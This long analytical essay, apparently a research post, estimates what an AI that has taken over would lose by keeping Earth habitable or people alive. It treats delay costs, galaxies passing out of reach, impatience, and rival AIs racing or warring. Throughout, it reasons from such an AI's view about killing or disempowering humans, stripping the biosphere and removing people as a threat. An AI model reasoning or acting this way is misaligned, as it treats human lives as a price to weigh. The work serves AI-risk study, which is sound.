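In year 12 the careful AI is about a year behind the careless one. By year 20 it is two days behind, although it had only a thirty-second as much industry when it left Earth as the careless AI had when it left. Each AI loses half its size once, when it moves into space, and the careful AI takes that loss earlier.

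The result depends on an industry being able to move into space as easily in year 7 as in year 12. If the careful AI had to use cruder rockets and lost three-quarters of what it shipped, while the careless AI lost only half, the careful AI would stay a year behind permanently. If no factory could copy itself in space until year 12, the careful AI might be stuck at 128 units for five years. It would then be five years late, less any time it saved by preparing while it waited.

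The length of this delay is probably the largest uncertainty in the cost of keeping Earth habitable. An AI could plausibly move its industry into space early. Sunlight in open space is nearly seven times as strong as the average over day and night at a sunny site on the ground. In a suitable orbit the sunlight is constant, so a power system there needs no batteries for the night. An AI could also mine asteroids for metals without fighting anyone, because nobody is using them. The waste heat of a factory in space doesn't warm Earth.

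A factory on Earth can order spare parts from thousands of others and cool itself with air and water, while a factory in space has to radiate its heat away. If the factory in space can make everything it needs except computer chips, it can grow only as fast as rockets deliver them. An AI that foresaw these problems could send up trial factories in its first few years. If this took 1% of its industry, it would delay the expansion by about five days, but it could prevent a delay of years.

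Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how soon an AI could do all this. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI noted that people often debate how capable AIs will be, but rarely how hard it would be to build a Dyson sphere or a self-copying probe. It proposed that researchers choose a technology, specify the number and abilities of the AIs, and estimate how long the work would take. It could think of only one public example, Binder's solar design for use on the ground.

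To estimate the delay from sparing Earth, one would need to know whether factories can copy themselves in space by about the seventh doubling. Some older work comes close to answering this, but it addresses what is possible and doesn't give a date. Epoch AI describes a study in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg took a 1980s design for a self-copying probe, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and worked through the physics. They argued that humanity could begin to colonise the whole reachable universe within decades. Calculations of this kind can be right long before anyone builds the technology. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He had shown that it was possible, but no one could have used his equation to predict that a rocket would first reach space 41 years later, in 1944.

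### Shelters and uploads

An AI that cared about people but not about Earth could avoid most of this. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says an AI would give up the most by preserving Earth, less by keeping people physically alive, and the least by keeping them only as uploads. He points out that an AI with a very weak wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans, destroy the biosphere and put people in a shelter.

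Sheltering people would barely delay an expansion, because nobody would need shelter until the industry was enormous. Suppose people in shelters ate food grown under lamps, and the farms turned 1% of their electricity into food energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so each person would need 10 kilowatts of electricity, and eight billion people would need 80 terawatts. That is four times the world's energy use today, so an AI could not provide it at the start. But after the industry had doubled nine times, when its waste heat would be enough to warm Earth by 6 degrees, the shelters would need less than 1% of its energy. Setting that energy aside would delay the AI by about four days.

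People would still need farms and clean water to survive the first several years, so shelters would not reduce the resources needed to feed them during that time. With shelters, though, the AI would not have to keep the planet cool or leave Earth before it is ready.

Uploads need computers and electricity but no food. Greenblatt thinks an AI might give up about a trillionth of its eventual resources by keeping people only as uploads, and probably less than a billionth by preserving Earth. If these losses are proportional to the delays behind them, and keeping Earth habitable delays the expansion by a month, then keeping people as uploads would delay it by about 45 minutes. Until the AI can scan a human brain well enough to run a copy, though, it has to keep people's bodies alive, like any other AI that spares people. Many people would also refuse to be uploaded. Greenblatt counts an upload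 as a death if the person didn't consent and would still object after thinking it over, so by his definition an AI that uploaded everyone by force would not have spared them all.

### How good are the published estimates?

Christiano and Greenblatt have both published estimates of the delay. Christiano estimated that keeping Earth livable would delay an expansion by closer to a month than a year, but warned that the true figure is complicated to work out because it depends on how the AI's growth unfolds. He thought the delay would be hours or days on the views he associated with MIRI, which he considered implausible. He didn't explain the difference, but one would expect it if an AI's technology improved so quickly that its industry doubled in hours or days. He also thought that climate damage from fast industrial growth endangered people much more than the loss of sunlight to a Dyson sphere,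 and that the energy an AI could get by burning the biosphere was negligible by comparison.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimated that keeping people physically alive, which an AI could do in shelters, would cause a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. For preserving Earth, he estimated the share of the AI's resources required but gave no separate delay, so his estimate and the similar one above don't confirm each other. Neither came with a calculation, and Greenblatt described his post as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

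An industry that doubles once a year would lose a month by growing just 1% more slowly for eight doublings. To keep Earth habitable and lose only a month, an AI would have to feed people from a small part of its starting capacity, or grow first, before meeting their needs required a sacrifice. It could not rely on today's solar panels for even one doubling where fossil fuels would have been faster. It would also need factories that could copy themselves in space before it had to stop growing on Earth. A very capable AI may be able to do all of this, but a delay of between a month and a few years is easier to defend.

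A one-month delay is more plausible if the industry grows faster. If it doubled every month instead of every year, each of these delays would be a twelfth as long, and even a wait of five doublings would last only five months. Accelerating growth would also help, because the longest wait, measured in doublings, comes late, when each doubling takes less time. In the example where the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings, an AI without space factories would wait about ten and a half months between the seventh and twelfth doublings, compared with five years at a constant one-year doubling time.

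Greenblatt's estimate is easier to accept than Christiano's, because people in shelters don't need a cool planet. If industry doubled every year, the shelters themselves would delay the expansion by days, and most of the remaining delay would come from feeding people in the first few years. Feeding them would add about a week if robots took over only after the industry had grown eightfold, and nearly two months if the AI could have used a tenth of the world's industry from the first day.

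## Does an early delay cost a single AI much in the long run?

Keeping Earth habitable would probably delay an expansion by between a month and a few years. A single AI has no competitors, and a few years is short compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. But the delay comes while the industry is still doubling, and distant galaxies move out of reach in the meantime.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI would have reason to hurry because energy from the biosphere could speed up its work or its probes, letting it reach galaxies it would otherwise miss. If every square metre of Earth's land yielded ten days' worth of sunlight, the figure he recalled, the total would equal roughly forty years of the world's present energy use. An industry that doubled every seven months could run on that for five to six doublings. This is a real gain, but an AI with plenty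 of coal and gas could get much of it without burning forests.

Compounding makes the gain from using resources early look far larger. Today's energy use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's whole output, which is an increase of about 18 trillion times. By that reckoning, an AI that leaves one power station idle on its first day ends up 18 trillion power stations short.

### What a ceiling does to the loss

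An early shortfall compounds only while growth continues. An expander that doubles every year and starts 5% smaller stays 27 days behind where it would have been. On the day it would otherwise have reached the Sun's full output, it falls short by nearly a trillion times the world's current energy use. It reaches full output 27 days later, and the shortfall ends.

Besides those 27 days of sunlight, the AI loses something further away, because everything it does afterwards also happens 27 days late, including the launch of probes to other galaxies. Let R(t) be the resources it could ever reach if it launched at time t, and let T be the launch date it could have kept. A delay of d then costs it

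**R(T) − R(T + d) ≈ d × (the rate at which reachable resources are shrinking at time T)**

In this formula, the long-run loss depends only on the length of the delay and the rate at which resources become unavailable. The doubling time and the number of doublings help determine how long the delay is, but a one-month delay causes the same loss after 44 doublings as after four.

### How fast galaxies pass out of reach

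The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies.

The radius shrinks by about one light year a year, measured on a grid that stretches along with space. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportion of the volume lost each year is three times the proportion of the radius lost:

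3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 ÷ 5.5 billion

Ord gives the rate as about one part in 5 billion a year. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars a second. Gravity binds galaxies into groups, so they are lost a group at a time, but on average the AI that Soares described would have to save four months to reach one more galaxy.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 trillionth |
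| 1 month | 17 trillionths, or about 2 parts in 100 billion |
| 1 year | a fifth of a billionth |
| 5 years | 1 billionth |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 50 million years | 1% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |

The last three rows are Ord's figures, and the others follow from his yearly rate. Ord found that the proportion of galaxies lost to a delay barely changes for any probe speed between 2% and 100% of light speed. A probe that maintains a tenth of light speed gets a tenth as far, so the AI reaches only a thousandth of the volume, but it also loses only a thousandth as many galaxies to a delay.

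### Launching the probes

The sum assumes that a delayed AI eventually sends out as many probes as it would have sent on time. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours* that launching them would take very little of the AI's resources. If it took most of them, the assumption would be doubtful.

"Eternity in Six Hours" describes a plan in which machines on Mercury begin with one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels power mines, and electromagnetic launchers throw the mined material into space, where factories turn it into mirrors and collectors that beam more power back to the mines. Even if each batch takes five years to process and put in place, the machines dismantle the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The finished swarm of collectors then powers the launch of probes to other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can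 copy itself, and a fusion rocket to slow it down on arrival. Sending two probes at 80% of light speed to each of about 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's energy output.

No one has built a 30-gram machine that copies itself, and the plan shows only that known physics seems to allow one. With a 500-tonne machine, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as the upper limit, the launches would take about 11,400 years. The average probe would wait half that time, and the delay would lose about one part in a million of the reachable galaxies. That loss is very small, though far larger than the loss from a month's delay.

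Their plan also allows a check on the ceiling argument. Growing from one square kilometre to a complete shell takes about 55 doublings, so each doubling takes about seven months on average. Even if the machines had started with half a square kilometre, they would have finished only about seven months late and lost roughly one galaxy in nine billion.

The speed of the probes matters far more than the date they leave. At 99% of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could reach 4.1 billion galaxies, more than five times as many as at 80%. (Armstrong and Sandberg count fewer galaxies than Ord because they include only bright ones and let the probes slow down as space expands.) An AI that spent a thousand years learning to build the faster probes would lose one galaxy in five million by waiting, but it would still reach five times as many as it could have with the slower probes.

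Soares's argument therefore conflates faster probes with an earlier start. Faster probes would be very valuable, but burning the biosphere would do little to provide them, since the AI launches them with the Sun's energy. Burning it could let the AI start earlier, but an earlier start has very little value for a lone expander. An AI that wanted to spend some years improving its probes anyway might lose nothing by growing more slowly in the meantime.

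### How the published estimates compare

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing people. At Ord's rate, an AI would lose that much from a delay of between two days and five years. A delay of one month, which Christiano thought most likely, would lose it 17 trillionths, near the low end of his range.

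Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates the proportion lost at "well less than one billionth". That holds easily for a one-month delay, and it still holds for a one-year delay, which would lose the AI about 0.2 billionths. The AI would lose about 0.6 billionths if keeping Earth habitable took three years, and a billionth if it had to wait five years for factories that could copy themselves in space. The two estimates of the proportion are therefore more robust than the estimates of the delay behind them. Someone who thinks a month is far too optimistic can still accept that the loss is around a billionth or less.

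Greenblatt also says that the slowdown is probably the largest part of what an AI gives up by keeping people alive. It is the largest part by an enormous margin. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If the true number is in the middle of that range, an AI that had already launched its probes could give up the Sun forever and lose only as much as it would from a 16-microsecond delay. It would lose far less by leaving a small hole in a Dyson shell to keep Earth lit. Nearly all of the loss from sparing Earth comes from the early years, when the AI is still short of resources.

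All of these figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that accelerates the universe's expansion keeps a constant density. If dark energy weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, no galaxy would pass permanently out of reach, and an AI would lose less by delaying. If dark energy grew stronger, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, so an AI would have less time. A month would still be less than a billionth of the remaining future unless that future were shorter than about 80 million years.

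Stars also burn while an AI is delayed. The Sun has roughly five billion years left, so a month's delay wastes 17 trillionths of its remaining light, about the same as the fraction of galaxies lost in that month. This matters only to an AI that relies on starlight for energy. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter that falls into a black hole can give off 5.7%. The lost starlight would hardly matter to an AI that could get energy this way.

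If travel between galaxies turns out to be impossible, the AI would be limited to this galaxy, or at most to the 55 that gravity holds together in the Local Group. Those galaxies will never move out of reach, so by delaying a month the AI would lose only the starlight emitted during that month.

### Which goals respond to the galaxies, and which to the proportion?

A month's delay forfeits about 2.6 × 10³⁵ potential lives at Bostrom's rate of 10²⁹ a second, or 17 trillionths of the available resources at Ord's rate.

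In *The precipice* (2020), Ord wrote that the relative loss is what matters, and his later paper gives examples. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved spacecraft speed, the chance of success, or what a civilisation did with each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. Each of these benefits grows with the number of galaxies, as does the loss from delay, so only the proportions matter. Bostrom's claim that reducing risk by one percentage point justifies ten million years of delay works in the same way, though Ord's table suggests that this reduction would justify about fifty million.

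There is only one living Earth, whether the AI reaches a thousand galaxies or 20 billion. A month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy on average, so an AI that adds up everything it values in a single unit has to weigh Earth against that quarter of a galaxy. Having billions of other galaxies doesn't make that loss any smaller in its total.

*The astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even an AI doing exactly what people asked could treat a tiny delay as worse than the death of everyone alive. In its example, people tell the AI to use the universe's energy to create as much human value as possible, and the AI counts future lives as much as present ones. At Bostrom's rate, a delay of about a tenth of an attosecond, in which light crosses a quarter of a hydrogen atom, would lose as many future lives as there were people then alive, 7.9 billion. If the future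 people are biological rather than simulated, the equivalent delay is a bit less than a thousandth of a second. Such an AI would not wait for people to leave their homes, let alone agree to be uploaded. A reader objected that anyone who always sacrifices the present for a greater future never gets any of those futures. The author replied that the accessible universe is finite, so the sacrifices must end somewhere.

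Giving human lives some weight doesn't protect them if an AI trades them off against stars. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each usable star as a gain of 1,000. The commenter thought this AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive, since 8 billion deaths would outweigh the Solar System, though not the whole reachable universe. But the AI would compare those deaths with the stars it would lose by slowing down. It would trade everyone alive for 8 million stars, and at Ord's rate about that many become unreachable every two minutes. To accept a month's delay, it would have to count each death about 20,000 times as heavily.

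An AI would care about the proportion instead if it set aside a small part of its resources for minor concerns, or if its satisfaction levelled off. If the first billion galaxies gave it nearly everything it wanted, it would hardly miss a quarter of a galaxy from the other 19 billion. Bostrom cautions, though, that delay can seem a very large loss even to someone whose values don't add up perfectly. Someone might value diversity, which increases more slowly as the population grows, and still regard the waste as enormous if another significant part of what they value keeps adding up. Sparing Earth would lose an AI only a small proportion of its resources, but nobody knows which of these patterns its goals would follow, so it might not consider the loss small.

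### Impatience

An AI that cares about the near future more than the distant future loses much more from a delay. Suppose it values anything a year from now about 1% less than the same thing today. A month's delay pushes its whole future back by a month, which lowers the value of that future by about a twelfth of 1%, or 0.08%. That is about fifty million times the loss from galaxies passing out of reach.

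| Discount rate per year | Time for value to halve | Loss from a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 0.8% |
| 1% | 70 years | 0.08% |
| 1 part in 80,000 | 55,000 years | 1 part in a million |
| 1 part in 80 million | 55 million years | 1 part in a billion |

The loss from a month's delay stays under a billionth only if the AI's discount rate is about one part in a hundred million a year or less. Almost any impatience a person would recognise implies a far higher rate.

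An AI that discounts the future at 1% a year would place almost no value on other galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light years away, so reaching it would take at least 2.5 million years, and discounting over that time divides the value of anything there by a number with more than ten thousand digits. Such an AI would want to use the Sun and perhaps the nearest stars quickly. It would still let its industry grow before using much of it, because machines that double every year return 100% and the AI discounts by only 1%. Only an AI that discounted by more than 100% a year would rather use the machines at once than have them build more.

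Greenblatt treats impatience as an exception to his argument, and counts an AI as impatient if a month's delay would make it lose much more than one part in a million of the value. He adds that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from taking over, especially if much of the value is gone by the time it succeeds, and is more likely to accept a deal from people.

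His reply works only if the AI discounts steeply. If a takeover took five years, an AI that discounted at 50% a year would lose 87% of the prize by waiting, and might well prefer a deal. At 1% a year it would lose only 5%, which would hardly deter it, but it would still lose 0.08% from a month's delay. At 0.01% a year, it would lose 0.05% over five years and about eight parts in a million over a month. So at a wide range of discount rates, an AI would be patient enough to take over but too impatient for Greenblatt's billionth to apply.

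An AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible might also store its fuel and wait. Ord explains that erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings, and that the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years the same energy might power a trillion times as much computing, if hardware could work at such temperatures, although other researchers dispute the benefit of waiting. An AI that waited would lose no computing time from a month's delay at the start, but it would lose the galaxies it could no longer reach.

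### The risk of waiting

A patient AI may still hurry if it could lose everything. If it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year until it spreads beyond the Solar System, each month of delay on Earth reduces the expected value of its future by 0.08%, as a 1% annual discount rate would.

People could be one source of that risk. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking them apart is probably easier than protecting everything the AI owns from the next one. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it to well below a billionth. Another commenter observed that several AI guards per person would not use much more energy than the people do.

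Guarding people seems to take few resources, but even a one-in-a-billion risk is large in this comparison. If serious inconvenience meant losing everything, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would be as bad for a patient AI as a five-year delay, or sixty times as bad as the month it might spend sparing Earth. The guards would have to reduce the risk below about 17 in a trillion before the delay became the larger loss. For a single AI, then, whether people can threaten it probably matters more than what their land and energy are worth.

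An AI that strips Earth as fast as possible might damage machines it can't yet replace, or send out probes that fail. By Ord's figures, a year of extra testing would be worth the delay if it raised the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. A patient AI would choose the safer schedule, whether that meant getting rid of people sooner or growing more slowly alongside them.

### Goals with a deadline, or about Earth

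The ceiling argument fails for an AI that wants as much as possible by a fixed date, if that date comes before growth ends, because the AI has no time to catch up. Suppose an AI's industry doubles every year, and the AI wants it to be as large as possible in year 20, when it will still be 24 doublings short of using the Sun's full output. Starting a month late makes the industry 5.6% smaller on that date. A one-year delay leaves it half the size, and a three-year delay leaves it an eighth of the size.

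People can have goals of this kind too. Bostrom considered a utilitarian who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway, not about creating more of them. This person wants safety, but also wants advanced technology to arrive in time for people alive today to have their lives extended and enjoy it. A delay of some years would be trivial compared with the lifetime of a galaxy, but it could deprive those people of nearly everything. An AI that wanted to do something for a particular person, or finish a project while its makers could still see it, would be in a similar position.

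If an AI's goal is about Earth itself, the size of the universe doesn't matter. Christiano gave the example of an AI that wants to turn Earth itself into a giant data centre. It could reach 20 billion galaxies and still not have what it wanted, so by sparing Earth it would give up almost everything it values, instead of 17 trillionths of it. He listed such goals, along with high discount rates and a dislike of humans, among the main reasons an AI might kill people. He considered all of these together more likely than an AI that killed people only because it didn't care.

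### An AI that doesn't care at all

An AI that places no value on Earth would still take the tiny gain. As Soares points out, such an AI gains by burning the biosphere as long as the biosphere contains more energy than it would take to collect, however much energy the AI can find elsewhere. Even if the AI never touched the biosphere, it would freeze Earth by enclosing the Sun.

By waiting a month, the AI would lose a quarter of a galaxy on average and gain nothing it valued. It would have no reason to accept even a loss a million times smaller. Heat and pollution from its factories would also harm people, without the AI singling them out, unless it took trouble to prevent this.

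Christiano complained that the post didn't address whether an AI might care a little, which he considered the main question when the AI would lose so little. Soares answered that he meant only to explain what an indifferent AI would do. A loss of 17 trillionths is consistent with both positions, since even a slight preference could outweigh it, but an indifferent AI would still not accept it.

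## How does rivalry between AIs change the cost?

A single AI that expands a month late loses about 17 trillionths of the galaxies it could have reached. If a second AI is competing for the same galaxies, the late AI also loses whatever its rival takes in the meantime, which could be hundreds of millions of times as much.

Christiano wrote in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that a society of AIs gains almost nothing in the long run by expanding a few days sooner, but one AI that gets a few days ahead of the others can end up with a much larger share of the resources. AIs at war might have to grow at full speed, or take what people are using, to win. At the time, he considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

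In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt includes an industrial race among the situations in which AIs' slight wish to keep people alive would not save them. He says this applies only if the AIs fail to coordinate and keeping people alive would take a substantial fraction of the resources of any AI that tried it. He puts the total chance of all such situations at about 20%, including those in which AIs are impatient or never get around to acting on a minor wish. Even if only some AIs want to expand quickly, the expansion goes ahead unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them.

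### From a delay to a share

Suppose two AIs start with industries of the same size, and both industries double in every period of length D. One AI spares Earth and falls behind by a delay d, while the other expands at once. On any later date the restrained AI has completed d/D fewer doublings, so its industry is 2^(−d/D) times the size of its rival's. If the two finally divide everything in proportion to size, the restrained AI's share is

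**share = 1/(1 + 2^(d/D))**

| Delay | Doubling every year | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 49.9% | 48.9% | 45% |
| 1 month | 48.6% | 33% | 5% |
| 1 year | 33% | 0.02% | practically nothing |
| 5 years | 3% | practically nothing | practically nothing |

At a one-year doubling time, a month's delay lowers the restrained AI's share from 50% to 48.6%. That is a loss of nearly 300 million of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, while a lone AI would lose less than one galaxy on average from the same delay. The rival gets nearly all the galaxies the restrained AI loses, so the two AIs together lose hardly anything. If both waited a month, each would keep its half, but each would have to trust the other to wait.

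An AI with a lead of Christiano's "couple of days" would not win a much larger share at this rate of growth. A two-day lead adds a tenth of a percentage point to its share if industry doubles every year, five points if it doubles every week, and 17 if it doubles every two days. For his claim to hold at slower rates, something else, perhaps a war, would have to magnify a small lead.

Faster growth increases the loss from restraint, as in the table, only if the delay stays the same length. An AI that forgoes a fraction f of its starting capacity falls behind by D × log₂(1/(1 − f)), where D is the doubling time. Substituting this delay into the share formula cancels D and gives a share of (1 − f)/(2 − f). An AI that set aside a tenth of its starting capacity for people would therefore end up with 47.4%, whether its industry doubled every year or every week.

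Some delays, such as the months crops take to ripen, don't shrink as industry speeds up. If two AIs started out equal and one waited three months for a last harvest before building over its farmland, the one that waited would end up with 46% of their combined industry at a one-year doubling time and about 0.01% at a one-week doubling time.

An AI that holds back also loses a larger fraction of its share if it has many rivals. If one of ten equal AIs waited a month, its share would fall from 10% to 9.5%. It would lose 5% of the share it would otherwise have had, compared with 2.9% if there were only two AIs.

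### Slower growth and head starts

An AI that accepts slower growth than its rival falls further behind for as long as the restraint lasts. Suppose two AIs start out equal, and one grows 1% more slowly during the 44 doublings between today's energy use and the Sun's full output. It completes 43.56 doublings while the other completes 44, and ends up with about 42% of their combined energy use. If the restraint applies only to the first eight doublings, while industry is still on Earth, the slower AI ends up with 48.6%. If it grew 10% more slowly over those eight doublings, it would fall 0.8 doublings behind and end up with about 36%.

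Rivalry also increases what an AI loses by keeping promises to people. An AI that always gave people a tenth of its output would grow by 90% a year while its rival doubled every year. It would have 37% of the two AIs' combined industry after ten years and less than 10% after 44 years. If it instead reserved a fixed amount equal to a tenth of its starting capacity, it would have 47% on both dates.

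An AI racing a rival could avoid most of this loss by being generous later. During the race it could give people only what they needed to survive, then share its winnings once there was nothing left to claim. Its probes would need hardly any extra memory to carry an instruction to be kind on arrival, so it could expand almost as fast as an AI with no such plans. But it couldn't wait until after the race to spare Earth, because its own factories and its rival's would already have ruined the planet. The closest it could come would be to scan people's brains and revive them as uploads after the race.

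Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. In a race between two AIs, the one with that head start would get 80% of everything. He was thinking of states whose automated factories also make weapons, and he expects the machines' owners to reinvest most of the output to stay competitive. An AI that reinvested only half would double in size every 20 months instead of every 12, and after ten years it would be a sixteenth of its rival's size.

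An AI that is already ahead loses a smaller fraction of its share by waiting. If the larger of Binder's two economies paused for a month, its share would fall from 80% to 79.1%, a loss of about 1.2% of what it would have had. If the smaller one paused instead, it would also lose about 0.9 percentage points, but this would be 4.5% of what it would have had. Earth is therefore safer if the AI that wants to spare it has a clear lead than if that AI is trying to catch up.

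### When growth speeds up

With a constant doubling time, a single delay puts one rival behind the other by a fixed ratio. If industries grow faster as they get larger, that ratio widens over time. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) compares this to two cyclists riding 30 seconds apart. When they reach a downhill stretch, the leader speeds up first, and the 30-second gap becomes a longer and longer distance.

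David Roodman set out a general model of accelerating growth in a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He found that between 10,000 BCE and 2019, the world economy tended to double faster as it grew. To explain why, he imagined an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and an output of 1. If investment doubles the first three inputs, output doubles, because there are now two copies of the same economy. If technology doubles as well, each copy produces twice as much, and output rises to 4.

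The economy then has four times as much to invest. Each input gains four units instead of one and rises from 2 to 6. Since all the inputs, including technology, have tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36. Without improvement in technology, output would only have doubled in each round, so the acceleration comes from investing in technology along with everything else.

A simple equation for this kind of growth is dK/dt = K², where K is the size of an industry. Doubling the industry quadruples the amount it adds in a given time. An industry that starts at size K₀ reaches K₀/(1 − K₀t) at time t. The table compares an industry that starts at 1 with one that starts 5% smaller.

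| Time | Larger industry | Smaller industry | Smaller industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 9.7 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 16 | 14% |

The smaller industry follows the same path, always about 0.05 units of time late. With a constant doubling time, it would have kept 49%.

Under the equation, the larger industry would become infinite at time 1. Roodman takes such infinities as a sign that the model leaves out something that eventually matters. New inventions take time to spread, for example, and industry can run out of natural resources. When he added resources that the economy could exhaust, output shot up and then collapsed. The outcome of a race would depend on when a limit stopped the acceleration. In the table, the larger industry would end up about twice the size of the smaller if a limit stopped both at time 0.95, and six times the size if it stopped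 them at time 0.99.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same equation to countries. America's economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and would stay that way if both grew exponentially at the same rate. If growth accelerated and countries didn't trade, the largest economy would eventually produce almost everything. But economies that trade with each other grow as a unit, so with trade a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others together. The same would be true of an AI with several rivals, so a small sacrifice could matter a great deal if it took the AI's share of output from just above half to just below.

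Copying could prevent much of this divergence, because an idea can spread without its owner losing it. Suppose both industries use all the technology that either develops, so each one's growth rate depends on their combined size. They would accelerate together, and the smaller would stay at 95% of the larger. If copying also took less effort than inventing, the smaller could catch up, as Japan and China partly did with the United States.

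Forethought finds this the most convincing objection to its argument. It thinks a country would need a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, since rivals can hire spies, hack computers, or buy a robot and take it apart. AIs might keep secrets better than humans. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that once AIs do all the research, no humans will know anything worth leaking and no human spy could join the team. The commenter also expected hacking to get harder if the leader's AIs were more advanced than the attacker's. These arguments apply better to software than to machines, because a rival could still capture a robot and study it.

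### What fixes the final division?

The shares given so far hold only if the AIs divide everything in proportion to their sizes at the end of the race. Forethought thinks countries might divide the Solar System this way. A country with 60% of world output might take 60% of the Solar System, because the others would resist if it tried to take more. This would make its lead permanent without increasing it.

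Even then, the result would depend on when the division took place. In the earlier example, a careful AI stopped growing on Earth at 128 units and moved into space in year 7, while a careless one stayed until it had 4,096 units in year 12. In year 12, the careful AI has 34% of their combined industry, including nearly 2,000 units in space, where the careless one has none. By year 20, its share is 49.9%. If the AIs could claim asteroids and orbits by reaching them first, the careful AI might win most of the Solar System. A careless AI that expected this would expand into space early too, while continuing to grow on Earth. And if no factory could copy itself in space before year 12, the careful AI would still have 128 units that year, or 3% of the combined industry.

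A race for other stars could magnify a small difference in size. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's launches. The group with more resources sends a probe to every target its rival has chosen and uses its extra energy to make its probes faster, so it arrives first everywhere and takes everything. By this reasoning, an AI that waited a month and was 5.6% smaller than its rival would get no stars.

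Sandberg also found conditions that help the weaker side. Dust and gas between the stars limit how fast a probe can safely fly, and once both sides reach that limit, extra energy doesn't help. Secrecy helps too. Suppose all probes fly at the same speed, neither AI can see the other's launches, and each chooses its targets in random order. An AI that is 5.6% smaller can have sent about 94% as many probes by any given date, so it arrives first at 47% of the targets.

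The weaker side could also gather energy on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The weaker group would need 361 years to fly there directly. But if it first collects resources from nearby stars, it can launch a much faster probe and arrive after 214 years in total. The stronger group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

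A late launch matters less over long distances. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a probe can make up for a year's delay by flying about one part in a billion faster. A probe headed for the nearest star would have to fly at 81.3% of light speed instead of 80% to make up for a month's delay. An AI that fell slightly behind while sparing Earth could therefore lose some nearby stars and still win distant galaxies, if it used the time to design better probes.

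War could reward a small lead more than either of these races does. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses the idea that a country with twice its rival's output might be 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. With a constant one-year doubling time, an AI that waited a year would have half the output of a rival that didn't, while a one-month wait would leave a much smaller gap.

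How much a month of restraint matters in a war depends on how much a size advantage improves the odds of winning. If an AI's chance of winning were proportional to its size, the restrained AI would have a 48.6% chance of taking everything, so on average it would get as much as if resources were divided by size. If the odds instead followed the tenth power of the size ratio, its chance would fall to 36%. The month would then reduce its expected share by 14 percentage points instead of 1.4, not counting anything the war destroyed.

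The Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the first builder to start a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could have about five times as much energy as the next builder near the end of construction. It could use that energy for lasers or missiles, or place its collectors closer to the Sun and shade its rival's. After four years of growth, the first builder would have about 80 times its original collector area, so a rival starting then would need 80 times the original investment to catch up. A commenter replied that a one-year head start in exponential growth would be decisive, so rivals would never allow one. If the commenter is right, no AI in such a race would willingly delay its growth by a year to spare Earth.

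An attacker doesn't necessarily gain what a defender loses. Sandberg assumes that no one takes territory another has already claimed, partly because an advanced defender could destroy its own resources and leave the attacker with nothing. This threat protects settled star systems better than it protects factories during the first few years on Earth, when each AI is still building its defences and might have to abandon people to save itself.

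Borders fixed in advance would remove most of the reason to hurry, because an owner's share wouldn't depend on how fast it expanded. An AI with secure borders could wait a month and lose only the 17 trillionths of its own territory that passed out of reach. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* criticizes one such arrangement, from the 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, for making inequality permanent. According to that critique, permanent property rights over cosmic resources in the scenario's epilogue reflect how wealth was distributed before human-level AI.

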